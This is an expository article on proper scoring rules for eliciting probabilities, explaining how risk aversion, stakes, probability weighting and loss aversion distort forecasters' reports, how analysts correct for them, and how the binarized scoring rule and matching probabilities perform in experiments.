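# When Proper Scoring Rules Stop Rewarding Honesty: Risk Aversion and Stakes in the Outcome

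## What a proper scoring rule guarantees, and what it assumes

A scoring rule is a formula for paying a forecaster based on the probability she states for an event and whether the event happens. The rule is proper if her expected payment (the average of the possible payments, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is) is highest when she states the probability she actually believes. Statisticians developed the first proper scoring rules in the 1950s. Armantier and Treich (2010) note in *Eliciting Beliefs* that researchers have since applied them in meteorology, business, education, psychology, finance and economics.

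*Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs* (Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker, 2011) gives two reasons why simply asking a weather forecaster for her probability of rain tomorrow can fail. Many people do not think in probabilities about a single day, and a forecaster who does may have no reason to state hers carefully or truthfully. Paying her based on her report and the weather can give her a reason, but the obvious formula rewards exaggeration. Suppose she reports r and receives r dollars if it rains and 1 − r dollars if it stays dry. If she believes rain has probability 0.7, an honest report earns her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 dollars on average, while reporting that rain is certain earns 0.70. Under this linear rule, anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not earns the most on average by reporting that it is certain.

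### The quadratic rule

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier published a rule without this defect. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti arrived at the same idea independently. In the form that economists mostly use, the quadratic scoring rule pays

1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens,

1 − r² if it does not.

The forecaster starts with one dollar, so to speak, and loses the square of the distance between her report and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Write p for her belief. Her expected payment is

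p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²].

To find the best report, take the derivative with respect to r and set it to zero:

2p(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)r = 0, which gives r = p.

The left side simplifies to 2(p − r), which is positive when the report is below p and negative when it is above. The expected payment therefore rises until the report reaches her belief and falls afterwards, so the truthful report is the only maximum. Because of the squares, each further increase in r adds less to the payment for rain, at a rate of 2(1 − r), and takes more from the payment for a dry day, at a rate of 2r. At a report of 0.9, a small increase takes nine times as much from the dry-day payment as it adds to the rain payment, so it is worthwhile only if she believes rain is more than nine times as likely as no rain.

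Here is what the forecaster with a belief of 0.7 faces:

| Report | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Expected payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because every report earns the same, which also makes it useless. They also give a rigorous version of the statistician Leonard Savage's characterisation of proper rules, which is easiest to see on a graph. Any given report fixes two payments, one for each outcome, so its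 expected payment plotted against the belief p is a straight line. For the quadratic rule, the honest forecaster's expected payment is the curve 1 − p(1 − p), which dips in the middle. The line for each report r touches that curve at p = r and lies below it everywhere else. Every strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event has a strictly convex curve like this one, and the line for each report is a tangent to it. Different curves give different rules, including the logarithmic rule, which pays according to log r if the event happens and log(1 − r) if it does not.

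### How little a misreport costs

The expected payment under the quadratic rule can also take this form:

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The forecaster's report appears only in the last term, so a misreport lowers her expected score by exactly the square of its distance from her belief, whatever that belief is. A report that is off by 0.2 loses 0.04, which is why 0.5 and 0.9 both earn 0.75 in the table. A report that is off by 0.1 loses 0.01, a little over one per cent of the 0.79 that an honest report earns. If the rule pays at most a dollar, being off by 0.05 costs her a quarter of a cent.

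In real experiments, the expected payoff also changes little near the honest report. Armantier and Treich ran an experiment in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, in 2009, and the basic version paid up to 4,000 CFA francs, about nine dollars at the time. Subjects who reported a probability 0.1 away from the one they believed lost 40 francs in expectation, or roughly nine cents.

There is little room to design a rule that punishes small lies harder. Healy's *ExpEcon Methods* shows why for rules whose payments must stay between 0 and 1. The expected payment lost to a small misreport depends on how sharply the convex curve of an honest forecaster's expected payment bends at the forecaster's belief. The curve's slope equals the payment if the event happens minus the payment if it doesn't, so it stays between −1 and 1. This caps the curve's total bending between p = 0 and p = 1. The quadratic rule spreads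 that total evenly, so any other rule whose curve bends more at some beliefs must have one that bends less at others.

In practice, honesty has a clear but weak advantage, and a modest rival motive is enough to change the report. If a higher report brings the forecaster a side benefit worth 0.02 for every 0.1 she adds, her best report is p + 0.1, which gains her 0.02 in side benefit and lowers her expected score by only 0.01. Even a much smaller benefit would lead her to exaggerate slightly, because a very small departure from the truth barely lowers her expected score.

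### Utility and the dislike of risk

So far, the forecaster has cared only about expected payment. In the table, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same expected payment but differ greatly in risk. The report of 0.5 pays 75 cents for certain, while the report of 0.9 pays either 99 cents or 19 cents.

Economists describe the difference with a utility function, which assigns each sum of money a number for how much it is worth to the person. Expected utility theory models her as choosing the option with the highest average utility, weighted by her own probabilities. If utility rises in a straight line, each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, so maximising expected utility is the same as maximising expected payment, and she is called risk neutral. If the function is concave, each extra dollar is worth less than the last, so losing a dollar lowers her utility by more than gaining one would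 raise it. She is then risk averse, meaning that she prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payment.

If her utility is the square root of the payment, the sure 0.75 is worth about 0.87 to her and the gamble behind a report of 0.9 only about 0.83, so she now prefers the sure payment. The honest report of 0.7 is worth more than either, at about 0.88, but a report near 0.65 is slightly better still because it gives up almost no expected payment and narrows the gap between the two possible payments. Holt (2026) points out in *Belief elicitation and learning* that a risk-averse person can remove the risk by reporting equal probabilities.

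### What has to hold

Propriety is a property of the payment formula alone. For a proper rule to be incentive compatible, meaning that truthful reporting is the forecaster's best choice, several conditions on the forecaster and her circumstances must also hold. The first, just described, is that her utility is linear in the payment, at least over the range of sums the rule can pay.

Her choices must also follow expected utility, with her own probabilities as the weights. This is a separate requirement, because she can value every extra dollar equally and still give a 70 per cent chance of the better payment a weight of 0.6, in which case she reports 0.6. In rank-dependent utility models, the weight on an outcome depends on whether it is the better or the worse one. Kothiyal and colleagues treat expected utility as the special case in which the weights are ordinary probabilities. She must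 also have a definite probability in mind, but it need not be accurate, since a proper rule is meant to elicit her sincere belief even when she is badly wrong about the weather.

The guarantee also requires that the forecaster's other wealth not depend on the event. A farmer whose crop needs rain is richer on a wet day even before she is paid for a forecast, so if her utility is concave, an extra dollar is worth less to her on that day than on a dry one. Economists call this kind of interest in the outcome a stake. It doesn't affect her report if her utility is linear, meaning that every dollar is worth the same to her however rich she is.

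Finally, the guarantee assumes that neither the report nor anything else the forecaster does serves a second purpose. An employee may forecast that her project will finish on time because the forecast keeps the project funded. An investor may hedge by choosing her report so that the forecast payment offsets a loss in her portfolio. A forecaster who can influence the event may report a probability and then work to make it come out right. Armantier and Treich rule out this last possibility by assuming that the belief is fixed and that the forecaster cannot affect it. A second purpose can change the report even when utility is linear, as in the earlier example, where a side benefit moved the report of a risk-neutral forecaster.

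### Changing the size of the payments

The scale of the payments does not affect a risk-neutral forecaster's best report. If the designer multiplies every payment by a positive number a and adds a fixed fee b, the forecaster's expected payment becomes a times the old one plus b, which peaks at the same report. Adding a fee paid only when it rains doesn't change her best report either, because her report doesn't affect the fee's expected value. A larger scale does make misreporting more expensive, since under the quadratic rule, reporting r when she believes the probability is p lowers her expected payment by a(r − p)². The usual advice would therefore be to pay more to get more careful forecasts.

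That advice can backfire for a risk-averse forecaster. Larger payments make her richer on average, but they also widen the gap between her payoffs in the two outcomes. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) show in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* that which effect is stronger depends on the share of a gamble's value she would give up to be rid of the risk. If that share stays constant as the whole gamble grows (constant relative risk aversion), rescaling the payments doesn't change her report. If the share rises, higher pay moves her report further from her belief, and if it falls, higher pay moves her report closer. A forecaster who minds a given gamble less when she is richer will also report more truthfully if she is paid a fixed fee on top.

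When Armantier and Treich multiplied the payments by ten in Ouagadougou, subjects' reports moved further from the known probabilities of the dice rolls. When the payments were hypothetical, the average report was closer to the truth, but individual reports were noisier and subjects made more obvious mistakes, such as ranking a less likely event above a more likely one.

As the payments shrink toward zero, the best report provably approaches the belief, because any smooth utility curve is nearly straight over a small enough range. But Armantier and Treich caution that for some utility functions, cutting the payments first moves the report further from the belief and only later brings it back. Smaller payments also shrink the penalty for misreporting, which was only a matter of cents to begin with. A designer cannot safely measure a person's risk aversion at one scale and apply it at another,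 because it varies with the stakes and the setting, as Healy warns in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*.

### Signs that an assumption has failed

An analyst usually sees only reports, and must guess from their pattern which condition has broken down.

Reports may be too close to 0.5, which makes them too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. Risk aversion produces this pattern, but other things can too. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found reports biased toward the centre under a rule that pays in chances of winning a prize, where risk aversion should in theory have no effect. The pattern is also easy to miss when there are no known probabilities to compare the reports with. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller point out that forecasters with very overconfident beliefs could report probabilities closer to 0.5 than they believe and so appear well calibrated.

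A cluster of reports at exactly 0.5 points instead to a failure of expected utility, because the usual concave utility function does not explain it. Kothiyal and colleagues think it implausible that so many people hold a belief of exactly one half, and more likely that people with a range of beliefs around one half all report 0.5.

A forecaster's beliefs in an event and in its complement may not sum to 1. This discrepancy is mostly invisible in raw reports under the quadratic rule. A report of 0.6 on rain pays the same as a report of 0.4 on no rain, whether or not it rains, so a forecaster with consistent preferences gives two answers that sum to 1 even if both are distorted. The discrepancy appears when the analyst measures the two beliefs with separate bets. For example, a forecaster might value a prize for rain no more than a 45 per cent chance of the same prize, and a prize for dry weather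 no more than a 40 per cent chance.

A risk-averse forecaster with a stake in the event shifts her reports away from the outcome that pays her. For example, a farmer who profits from rain understates its probability so that her forecast earns more on dry days, when she needs the money.

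## Correcting reports from forecasters who are risk averse or weight probabilities

Curved utility shifts a forecaster's report predictably, so an analyst who knows the curve can work back from the report to the belief. Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy studied these shifts under the quadratic rule in 1970. According to the summary in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007), they found that a risk-averse forecaster moves her report towards equal probabilities, while a risk-seeking forecaster moves hers towards 0 or 1. In a calculation that Murphy and Winkler published in 1971, a risk-averse forecaster with a belief of 0.9 reports about 0.64.

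### Working back from the report

Write U for the forecaster's utility function and U′ for its slope, which is how much a little extra money is worth to her at a given payment. Under the quadratic rule she picks the report r that maximises

p·U(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p)·U(1 − r²).

A small increase in r still changes the two payments at rates of 2(1 − r) and 2r, but she now values each change according to the slope of her utility at that payment. At her best report the gain and the loss cancel:

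p(1 − r)·U′(1 − (1 − r)²) = (1 − p)r·U′(1 − r²).

Solving for p gives the belief behind any report strictly between 0 and 1:

p = r / [r + (1 − r)·U′(1 − (1 − r)²)/U′(1 − r²)].

With linear utility, the ratio of slopes is 1 and the formula reduces to p = r. If utility is concave and the report is above 0.5, the forecaster is paid more if the event happens, and extra money is worth less at that higher payment. The ratio is then below 1, and the belief is higher than the report.

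Suppose the square-root forecaster from the previous section reports 0.70. She is paid 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't. The slope of the square root at x is 1/(2√x), so the ratio of the slope at 0.91 to the slope at 0.51 is √(0.51/0.91), or about 0.749. Her belief is therefore 0.70/(0.70 + 0.30 × 0.749), or about 0.757.

A forecaster who likes risk makes the opposite error. If her utility is the square of the payment, the formula simplifies to p = (1 + r)/3, and the same report of 0.70 comes from a belief of 0.567.

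| Report | Belief if utility is the square root of the payment | Belief if utility is the square of the payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.533 |
| 0.7 | 0.757 | 0.567 |
| 0.8 | 0.867 | 0.600 |
| 0.9 | 0.954 | 0.633 |

With the squared utility, anyone whose belief exceeds two thirds reports that the event is certain. Kothiyal and colleagues give the example of a forecaster with a still stronger taste for risk, whose utility is e^(2.5x) and who thinks an event has a 50% chance. The honest report would pay her 0.75 whether or not the event happens. She prefers to gamble, so she reports either 0.14 or 0.86 and is indifferent between the two.

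### Changing the payment to fit the forecaster

In 1969 Winkler proposed adjusting the payment so that the report needs no correction. The designer pays the sum of money whose utility equals the ordinary score. For the square-root forecaster, that sum is the square of the score. A report of 0.7 earns her 0.91², or about 0.83, if it rains, and 0.51², or about 0.26, if it stays dry. Those sums have utilities of 0.91 and 0.51 to her. Her expected utility now equals her expected score, so she does best by reporting honestly.

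The designer has to know the forecaster's utility function before setting the payments, but Bickel observes that the designer may not know its general form or its parameters. A wrong guess creates a new distortion. For example, if the designer pays squared scores to a forecaster who is risk neutral, she will report 0.8 when she believes 0.6, like the risk lover in the right-hand column of the table.

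If the utility function is unknown, the designer might at least choose the rule under which risk aversion distorts reports least. Bickel compared the quadratic and logarithmic rules with the spherical rule, which scores a report of r as r/√(r² + (1 − r)²) if the event happens and (1 − r)/√(r² + (1 − r)²) if it does not. He scaled all three to give 1 for a correct report of certainty and 0 for a report of equal probabilities. He also assumed exponential utility, where a single amount, the risk tolerance, measures how large a gamble must be before risk aversion matters much. No report shifted by more than 0.04 under any of the rules when the risk tolerance was ten times the scale of the scores, but the largest shifts were about 0.20 when the two were equal. Over a wide range of cases, the maximum shift was smallest under the logarithmic rule and largest under the spherical rule.

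The reason is the gap between the two payments, which is the risk she bears. On Bickel's scaling, the gap is narrower under the logarithmic rule than under the quadratic rule for reports between 0.5 and about 0.90. Above that range, the logarithmic rule's gap grows without limit, so the advantage disappears for forecasters who are nearly certain. The logarithmic rule also doesn't limit losses, which makes it awkward to use with cash.

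Bickel's more useful finding may be that risk aversion has little effect on reports at ordinary stakes. For someone with a risk tolerance of $10,000, the multiplier on the logarithm could be as high as $1,400 before any report on a yes-or-no question moved by more than 0.03. Few experiments pay anything close to that. If concave utility were the only cause of misreporting, laboratory subjects playing for a few euros would report almost honestly.

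*A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) published reports from 93 subjects on events with known probabilities. *Lossed in translation* (Offerman and Palley, 2015) states that 15.3 per cent of those reports were exactly 0.5, when honest reporting would have produced 5 per cent. Concave utility does not explain the excess, because it gives subjects no reason to move their reports to exactly 0.5.

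### Why a range of beliefs produces the same report

Rank-dependent utility does supply a reason. It gives an event weight W when the event brings the better payment, and gives the worse payment the remaining 1 − W. A pessimist gives low weights to good outcomes, so her weight on rain when rain pays more and her weight on dry weather when dry weather pays more add up to less than 1.

Suppose those weights are 0.45 for rain and 0.40 for dry weather. A report of 0.5 pays her 75 cents either way. If she raises it to 0.51, she gets about a cent more if it rains and about a cent less if it stays dry. Rain is now the better outcome, so it gets a weight of 0.45 and dry weather gets the remaining 0.55, and she loses about a tenth of a cent in weighted value. If she lowers her report to 0.49, dry weather is the better outcome, so it gets 0.40 and rain gets 0.60, and she loses about a fifth of a cent.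 She therefore stays at 0.5.

The same holds whenever both weights are below one half. Curved utility does not change this, because both payments start from 75 cents and a cent is worth the same to her on either side. Under expected utility the two weights sum to 1, so unless they are exactly equal, one of them exceeds one half and moving in that direction makes her better off.

Kothiyal and colleagues calculate the width of the flat range for a forecaster with square-root utility who gives a known probability p the weight w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65) when the event pays more. Every belief between about 0.43 and 0.57 leads her to report 0.5, so no formula can recover her belief from that report.

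Outside the flat range, the analyst can still recover the belief by correcting for both utility and probability weighting. For reports above 0.5, the earlier formula now returns the weight w(p), and inverting w gives the belief. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues give the algebra for utility functions that are powers of the payment in *Appendix E. Algebraic Elaborations*. With the functions in Kothiyal's example, a report of 0.70 implies a weight of 0.757, as before, and a belief of about 0.87. Correcting for utility alone would close only a third of the gap between the report and the belief. Winkler's inverse-utility payment has the same limitation, which a later paper on such payments states in its title, *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*.

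### The risk correction

Measuring each forecaster's utility and probability weighting functions would be harder than measuring her belief. The risk correction of Offerman and colleagues avoids this by measuring how she distorts her reports on events with known probabilities, such as dice rolls.

1. Pay her under the quadratic rule for reports on many events with known probabilities, and plot her report against the probability.
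2. Pay her under the same rule for a report on the event of interest.
3. Find the known probability at which she gave that same report, and take it as her belief.

If a forecaster reports 0.62 both for rain and for a dice roll with a probability of 0.75, the analyst corrects her report for rain to 0.75. Her utility function and probability weighting distort both reports in the same way, so the analyst can make this correction without estimating those distortions. The dice questions should carry the same payments as the real ones, because risk aversion varies with the stakes.

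Sonnemans and Offerman had already tried a version of this in *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?* (2001). Subjects watched a series of twenty coin tosses and reported the probability that the coin was a false one, which repeated its previous outcome 70 per cent of the time. They then chose from nine menus of gambles with known probabilities. The gambles had the same payoffs as the quadratic rule, so each choice amounted to a report on a known probability. One subject's choices corresponded to an average report of 62.5 per cent when the true probability was 60 per cent, and 77.5 per cent when it was 70. If this subject reported 70 per cent for a coin, which is halfway between those two reports, the researchers put the belief at 65 per cent, halfway between the two true probabilities.

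The corrections were mostly small. Sonnemans and Offerman dropped three of the 21 subjects because their curves went down as well as up, which makes the inversion meaningless. For the other 18, 79 per cent of the reports were within 5 percentage points of the corrected belief, and the mean difference was 3.6 points. The average report was 60.8 per cent and the average corrected belief was 60.3 per cent. They concluded that subjects tend to report truthfully under the quadratic rule.

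That is hard to reconcile with the excess of 0.5 reports in 2009, though the two experiments differed in ways that could matter. The 2001 study paid for every decision, up to 1.25 guilders (about 56 US cents) each. Its menus also moved in steps of five percentage points, too coarse to pick up small distortions reliably. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues describe the later design in *Appendix D. Experimental Instructions*. Subjects saw a graph of a real share price from January to June and reported the probability that the price would be in a marked range on 31 December. After 100 such questions they answered 20 about a roll of two ten-sided dice, and these answers supplied the correction curve. One group earned up to €20 on a single question drawn at random from the 120. Other groups earned at most about 17 cents on each of the 120. A forecaster paid for many small bets has less risk to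 avoid on each, so the 2001 result may not carry over to a forecaster with a lot at stake on one answer.

Even after correction, the share-price reports violated additivity, the requirement that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive events sum to the probability that one or the other happens.

### Two ways to remove the flat range

Kothiyal and colleagues remove the flat range by making sure that the same outcome always pays more. They add a constant to one of the two payments, and for the quadratic rule the smallest constant that works is 1:

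2 − (1 − r)² if the event happens,

1 − r² if it does not.

Rain now pays between one and two dollars, and a dry day pays between nothing and one dollar. The extra dollar leaves the rule proper, as would any fixed fee paid only when it rains. Since rain is never the worse outcome, the pessimist gives it a weight of 0.45 whatever she reports. If her utility is linear, she reports 0.45 for rain, and she reports 0.40 for dry weather if the designer asks about it separately and moves the bonus to the dry day.

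The ordinary quadratic rule cannot elicit that second number, because a forecaster never chooses a report that pays her more in the less likely case. Offerman and colleagues had to infer the lower half of their correction curve by mirroring the upper half, which is valid only if beliefs in an event and its complement sum to 1. With the added constant, the analyst can measure both halves.

The raw reports still need correcting, sometimes by more than before. The bonus makes the forecaster richer when it rains, so if her utility is concave, she shades her report down. With square-root utility, a report of 0.5 under the modified rule corresponds to a weight of about 0.60. The analyst therefore has to repeat the dice questions with the bonus included. Offerman and Palley point out that Kothiyal and colleagues did not test the method in an experiment.

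Offerman and Palley base their own remedy on a different explanation of the flat range, which they attribute mainly to loss aversion. People mind falling short of what they expected more than they enjoy exceeding it. Offerman and Palley rescale the quadratic rule so that a report of 0.5 scores zero. A report of 0.7 then gains 0.64 if the event happens and loses 0.96 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 would gain 0.16 on average from that report. But if losses count 2.4 times as much as gains to her, which is roughly what earlier studies had estimated, she prefers to report 0.5 and score zero for certain. With no other distortion, every forecaster who weights losses this way and whose belief lies between 0.29 and 0.71 also reports 0.5.

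The adjusted rule divides every loss by a common factor L. If loss aversion is the only distortion, setting L to 2.4 cancels it, and the forecaster reports honestly. Allowing for typical probability weighting and for diminishing sensitivity to larger gains and losses raises the recommended L to 3.7.

The researchers tested the rule on 183 students in Amsterdam, who reported the probability that a random whole number from 0 to 100 would fall in a given range. Each student answered twenty such questions and was paid for one of them. The payment ranged from €3 to €15, and a report of 0.5 guaranteed €12. For a fourth group, the researchers inferred individual factors from each student's choice among twelve coin-flip gambles.

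| Losses divided by | Students | Average error (percentage points) | Reports of exactly 0.5 | Average shift towards 0.5 (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (ordinary rule) | 45 | 12.9 | 39.8% | 12.0 |
| 1.5 | 42 | 8.5 | 23.5% | 5.7 |
| 3.7 | 46 | 7.9 | 10.1% | −1.0 |
| Individual factor | 50 | 9.4 | 16.0% | 3.9 |

Only one question in twenty had a true probability close to 0.5, so honest reporting would have produced about 5 per cent in the fourth column. A factor of 3.7 removed nearly all the average bias, but individual errors still averaged about eight points. The difference in average error between factors of 1.5 and 3.7 was not statistically significant. Tailoring the factor to each student did not help, perhaps because one choice among gambles measures loss aversion poorly.

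### Accuracy against labour

The adjusted rule requires no extra work from the forecaster, who only sees a different payment table. This suits an experiment in which beliefs are a side question and the analyst cares about group averages. The rule is riskier to use with a single expert because it is no longer proper. A risk-neutral forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 would report about 0.85 when L is 3.7. Offerman and Palley tested the rule only on known probabilities, so their results show that it offsets distortions in reporting but provide little evidence of how it performs when the forecaster has to form a belief.

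An individual correction curve needs no assumption about the average person, but it requires about twenty extra questions per forecaster, and errors in her answers carry over into the corrected beliefs. These errors have the largest effect where the curve is shallow. The forecaster in Kothiyal's example reports 0.50 when she believes 0.57, and only about 0.575 when she believes 0.70. In that range, a five-point error in the report changes the inferred belief by about nine points. The extra questions are probably worth asking for one important forecaster, and asking some of them twice would show how noisy the curve is.

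### Whether the corrected number is a belief

The correction treats rain as if it were a dice roll, but people often dislike betting on unknown probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-averse forecaster may treat rain like a dice roll with a probability of 0.45 and dry weather like one with a probability of 0.40. Offerman and colleagues would read these numbers as her degrees of belief, which then need not sum to 1. Another reading is that her beliefs do sum to 1, and she values both bets less because she doesn't know the odds. Her belief in rain would then be between 0.45 and 0.60, depending on how much of the missing 0.15 belongs to rain.

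Kothiyal and colleagues follow Offerman's reading but acknowledge that decision theorists disagree about how much of ambiguity belongs to belief and how much to attitudes towards decisions. More dice questions would not settle this, because the odds of a dice roll are known and so the correction curve doesn't show how the forecaster reacts to unknown odds.

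## Paying in chances of a prize instead of money

Risk correction takes about twenty extra questions per forecaster, because utility functions differ from person to person. In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith described a payment that makes the shape of the function irrelevant. The forecaster either wins one fixed prize or gets nothing, and her report affects only her chance of winning. If P is that chance and M is the prize, her expected utility is

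P·U(M) + (1 − P)·U(0) = U(0) + P·[U(M) − U(0)].

Her expected utility depends on only two points of her utility curve, winning and not winning, so it is linear in P, her chance of winning. As long as she would rather win than not, she does best by making P as large as she can, however much she dislikes risk.

If the designer doesn't know a forecaster's attitude to risk, the payment has to be partly random. Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, prove that in this case no fixed schedule of money payments draws honest probabilities from every forecaster. Honesty is a forecaster's best choice only if the ratio of her utility's slopes at the two possible payments equals a value set by the schedule. Two forecasters with the same belief but different utility curves have different ratios unless the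 two payments are equal, and a schedule that rewarded honesty could make the payments equal for at most one reported probability.

### The binarized scoring rule

In 1987, Franklin Allen applied Smith's idea to the probability of an event, but his rule needs a draw from a fairly complicated distribution. Hossain and Okui's rule in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013) needs only a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

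1. The forecaster reports r.
2. The experimenter waits for the outcome and works out the squared error, which is (1 − r)² if the event happened and r² if it did not.
3. The experimenter draws the random number K, which depends on neither the report nor the event.
4. The forecaster wins the prize if her squared error is below K.

Suppose she believes rain has probability 0.7 and reports 0.7. If it rains, her squared error is 0.09, and she wins the prize if K exceeds that, which has probability 0.91. If it stays dry, her squared error is 0.49 and her chance of winning is 0.51. Her overall chance of winning is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79.

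For any report r, her chance of winning is 1 − (1 − r)² if it rains and 1 − r² if it stays dry. These are the quadratic rule's payments with chances in place of dollars, so her overall chance of winning is highest at r = p, as her expected payment was. The forecaster with square-root utility, who lowers her report to about 0.65 when the rule pays money, now reports 0.7. The penalty for a misreport is as small as before, since being off by 0.1 lowers her chance of winning by one percentage point, or her expected winnings by eight cents if the prize is $8.

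Experimenters can also run the rule without mentioning squares. They draw two random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, and the forecaster wins if the event happens and her report r is above the smaller number, or if the event doesn't happen and r is below the larger one. When the event happens, she loses only if both numbers exceed r, which has probability (1 − r)², so her chances of winning are the same as when the rule is stated with squares.

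### Matching probabilities

In a second method, the forecaster compares an event, such as rain, with known chances of winning a prize. Her matching probability for rain is the known chance she finds as good as getting the same prize if it rains. Edi Karni published a mechanism for eliciting this probability in 2009, and David Grether and Charles Holt had each described the idea earlier and less formally. Economists often call the mechanism the BDM method, after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, who used a similar device in 1964 to find out what people would pay for things.

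The method is easiest to follow as a list of 100 choices, the form Healy recommends. In every row, the first option is $8 if it rains. The second option is a 1 per cent chance of $8 in row 1, a 2 per cent chance in row 2, and so on up to certainty in row 100. The forecaster names the last row in which she prefers to bet on rain. The experimenter then draws one row at random and gives her the option she chose in that row.

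With many rows, a report of r gives her the bet on rain in a share r of them, where she wins with probability p. In the remaining rows she gets a known chance between r and 1, which averages (1 + r)/2. Her overall chance is

rp + (1 − r)(1 + r)/2.

Its slope with respect to r is p − r, so the best report is again r = p. She can also see this without the calculation. Suppose she believes 0.7. If she reports 0.6, she gets a 65 per cent chance of the prize in row 65, when she could have had the bet on rain, which she thinks has a 70 per cent chance of winning. If she reports 0.8, she gets the bet in row 75, when she could have had a 75 per cent chance. Either lie gives her the worse option in some rows and doesn't improve what she gets in any other row.

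The drawback is that she has even less incentive to report honestly, because a misreport lowers her chance of winning by (r − p)²/2, half the penalty under the binarized rule.

### What the forecaster still has to get right

The binarized rule exposes her to two layers of chance, the weather and then the draw. To see that honesty is best, she must recognise that 91 per cent if it rains and 51 per cent if it stays dry amount to 79 per cent overall. Economists call this reducing a compound lottery. Healy shows that the binarized quadratic rule is incentive compatible at every scale of payment only for forecasters who reduce compound lotteries correctly. The list requires a weaker assumption, that she prefers one set of choices to another if the first gives her a better option in some rows and a worse one in none.

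Probability weighting does no harm if the forecaster applies it to her overall chance of winning. Someone who treats 79 per cent as though it were 70 still prefers it to 78. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, the working paper behind their article, Hossain and Okui (2009) prove that the rule works for anyone who always prefers the higher overall chance of winning, whether or not she follows expected utility. Under the original version of prospect theory, the proof also requires that missing the prize has no positive value to her, so the result could fail if there is a consolation prize. Matching probabilities also works under this kind of weighting, because she distorts the chance of rain and the known chance in the same way.

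Both methods require the forecaster to act on definite probabilities, so they fail if she is averse to ambiguity. The earlier pessimist gives rain a weight of 0.45 and dry weather a weight of 0.40. She switches at row 45 in a list for rain and at row 40 in a separate list for dry weather, so her two truthful answers add up to only 0.85. Under the binarized rule, if she applies the same weights to chances of winning that she applied to cents, she reports 0.5, which gives her a 75 per cent chance of winning whatever the weather. The flat range therefore returns. The two lists would reveal that her weights add up to less than 1, but this single report does not. Both methods also fail when the forecaster has a stake in the event.

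### First tests of the binarized rule

Before anyone named the binarized rule, there was doubt about whether people treat chances of a prize as the theory requires. In 1999 Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink found that lottery rewards did not make laboratory subjects behave as if they were risk neutral, and did worse than money.

Hossain and Okui compared their binarized rule with the quadratic rule in an experiment with 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw the number of balls of each colour in an urn of 100 and reported the probability of drawing a particular colour. After ten unpaid practice rounds, they answered one paid question under each rule. The mean squared error was 170 under the quadratic rule and 106 under the binarized rule, or typical errors of 13.0 and 10.3 percentage points. The typical error therefore fell by less than 3 points. The working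 paper reports an improvement of 8 points, but that figure is the square root of the difference between the two mean squared errors.

As the theory predicts, students who were more risk averse in a separate task gave more distorted reports under the quadratic rule but not under the binarized rule. Reports under the binarized rule were still somewhat too close to the middle. When the true probability rose by 10 points, the average report rose by 9.2 points under the binarized rule, compared with 8.4 under the quadratic rule.

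Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same ranking when each subject faced only one of the rules, which is how most researchers use them. The binarized rule therefore improves on the quadratic rule, but neither experiment compared it with simply asking subjects what they believe.

### Whether the incentives push people towards the truth

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, argue that a payment scheme should work on real people as well as in theory. They propose two modest tests, both of which the binarized rule failed. The first is that telling subjects what the incentives are should make more of them report truthfully. The second is that most people who choose directly among the payoffs should pick the one that is best in theory.

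In the first test, students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the probability that the computer would select a red urn, which was 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8. They then reported that probability, with the correct answer on the screen, for a chance to win $8. All of them read that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning, but the groups, of about 60 students each, differed in what else they learned about the payoffs.

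| Information about payoffs | False reports | False reports when the truth was not 0.5 | Reports between the truth and 0.5, when the truth was not 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the statement that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| Verbal description of the two-draw procedure | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Exact chances for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Exact chances and a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |

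Exact information nearly doubled the rate of false reports, which missed by about 17 points on average. A false report can look attractive because of how the payoffs work. A student who knows that the probability is 0.8 but reports 0.7 lowers her chance of winning by 5 points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue. Her overall chance falls by one point, but she has to combine the two cases to see this. The calculator combines them for her, and Danz and colleagues estimate from its effect that failure to combine the chances explains about a quarter of the false reports. Risk aversion did not predict who misreported.

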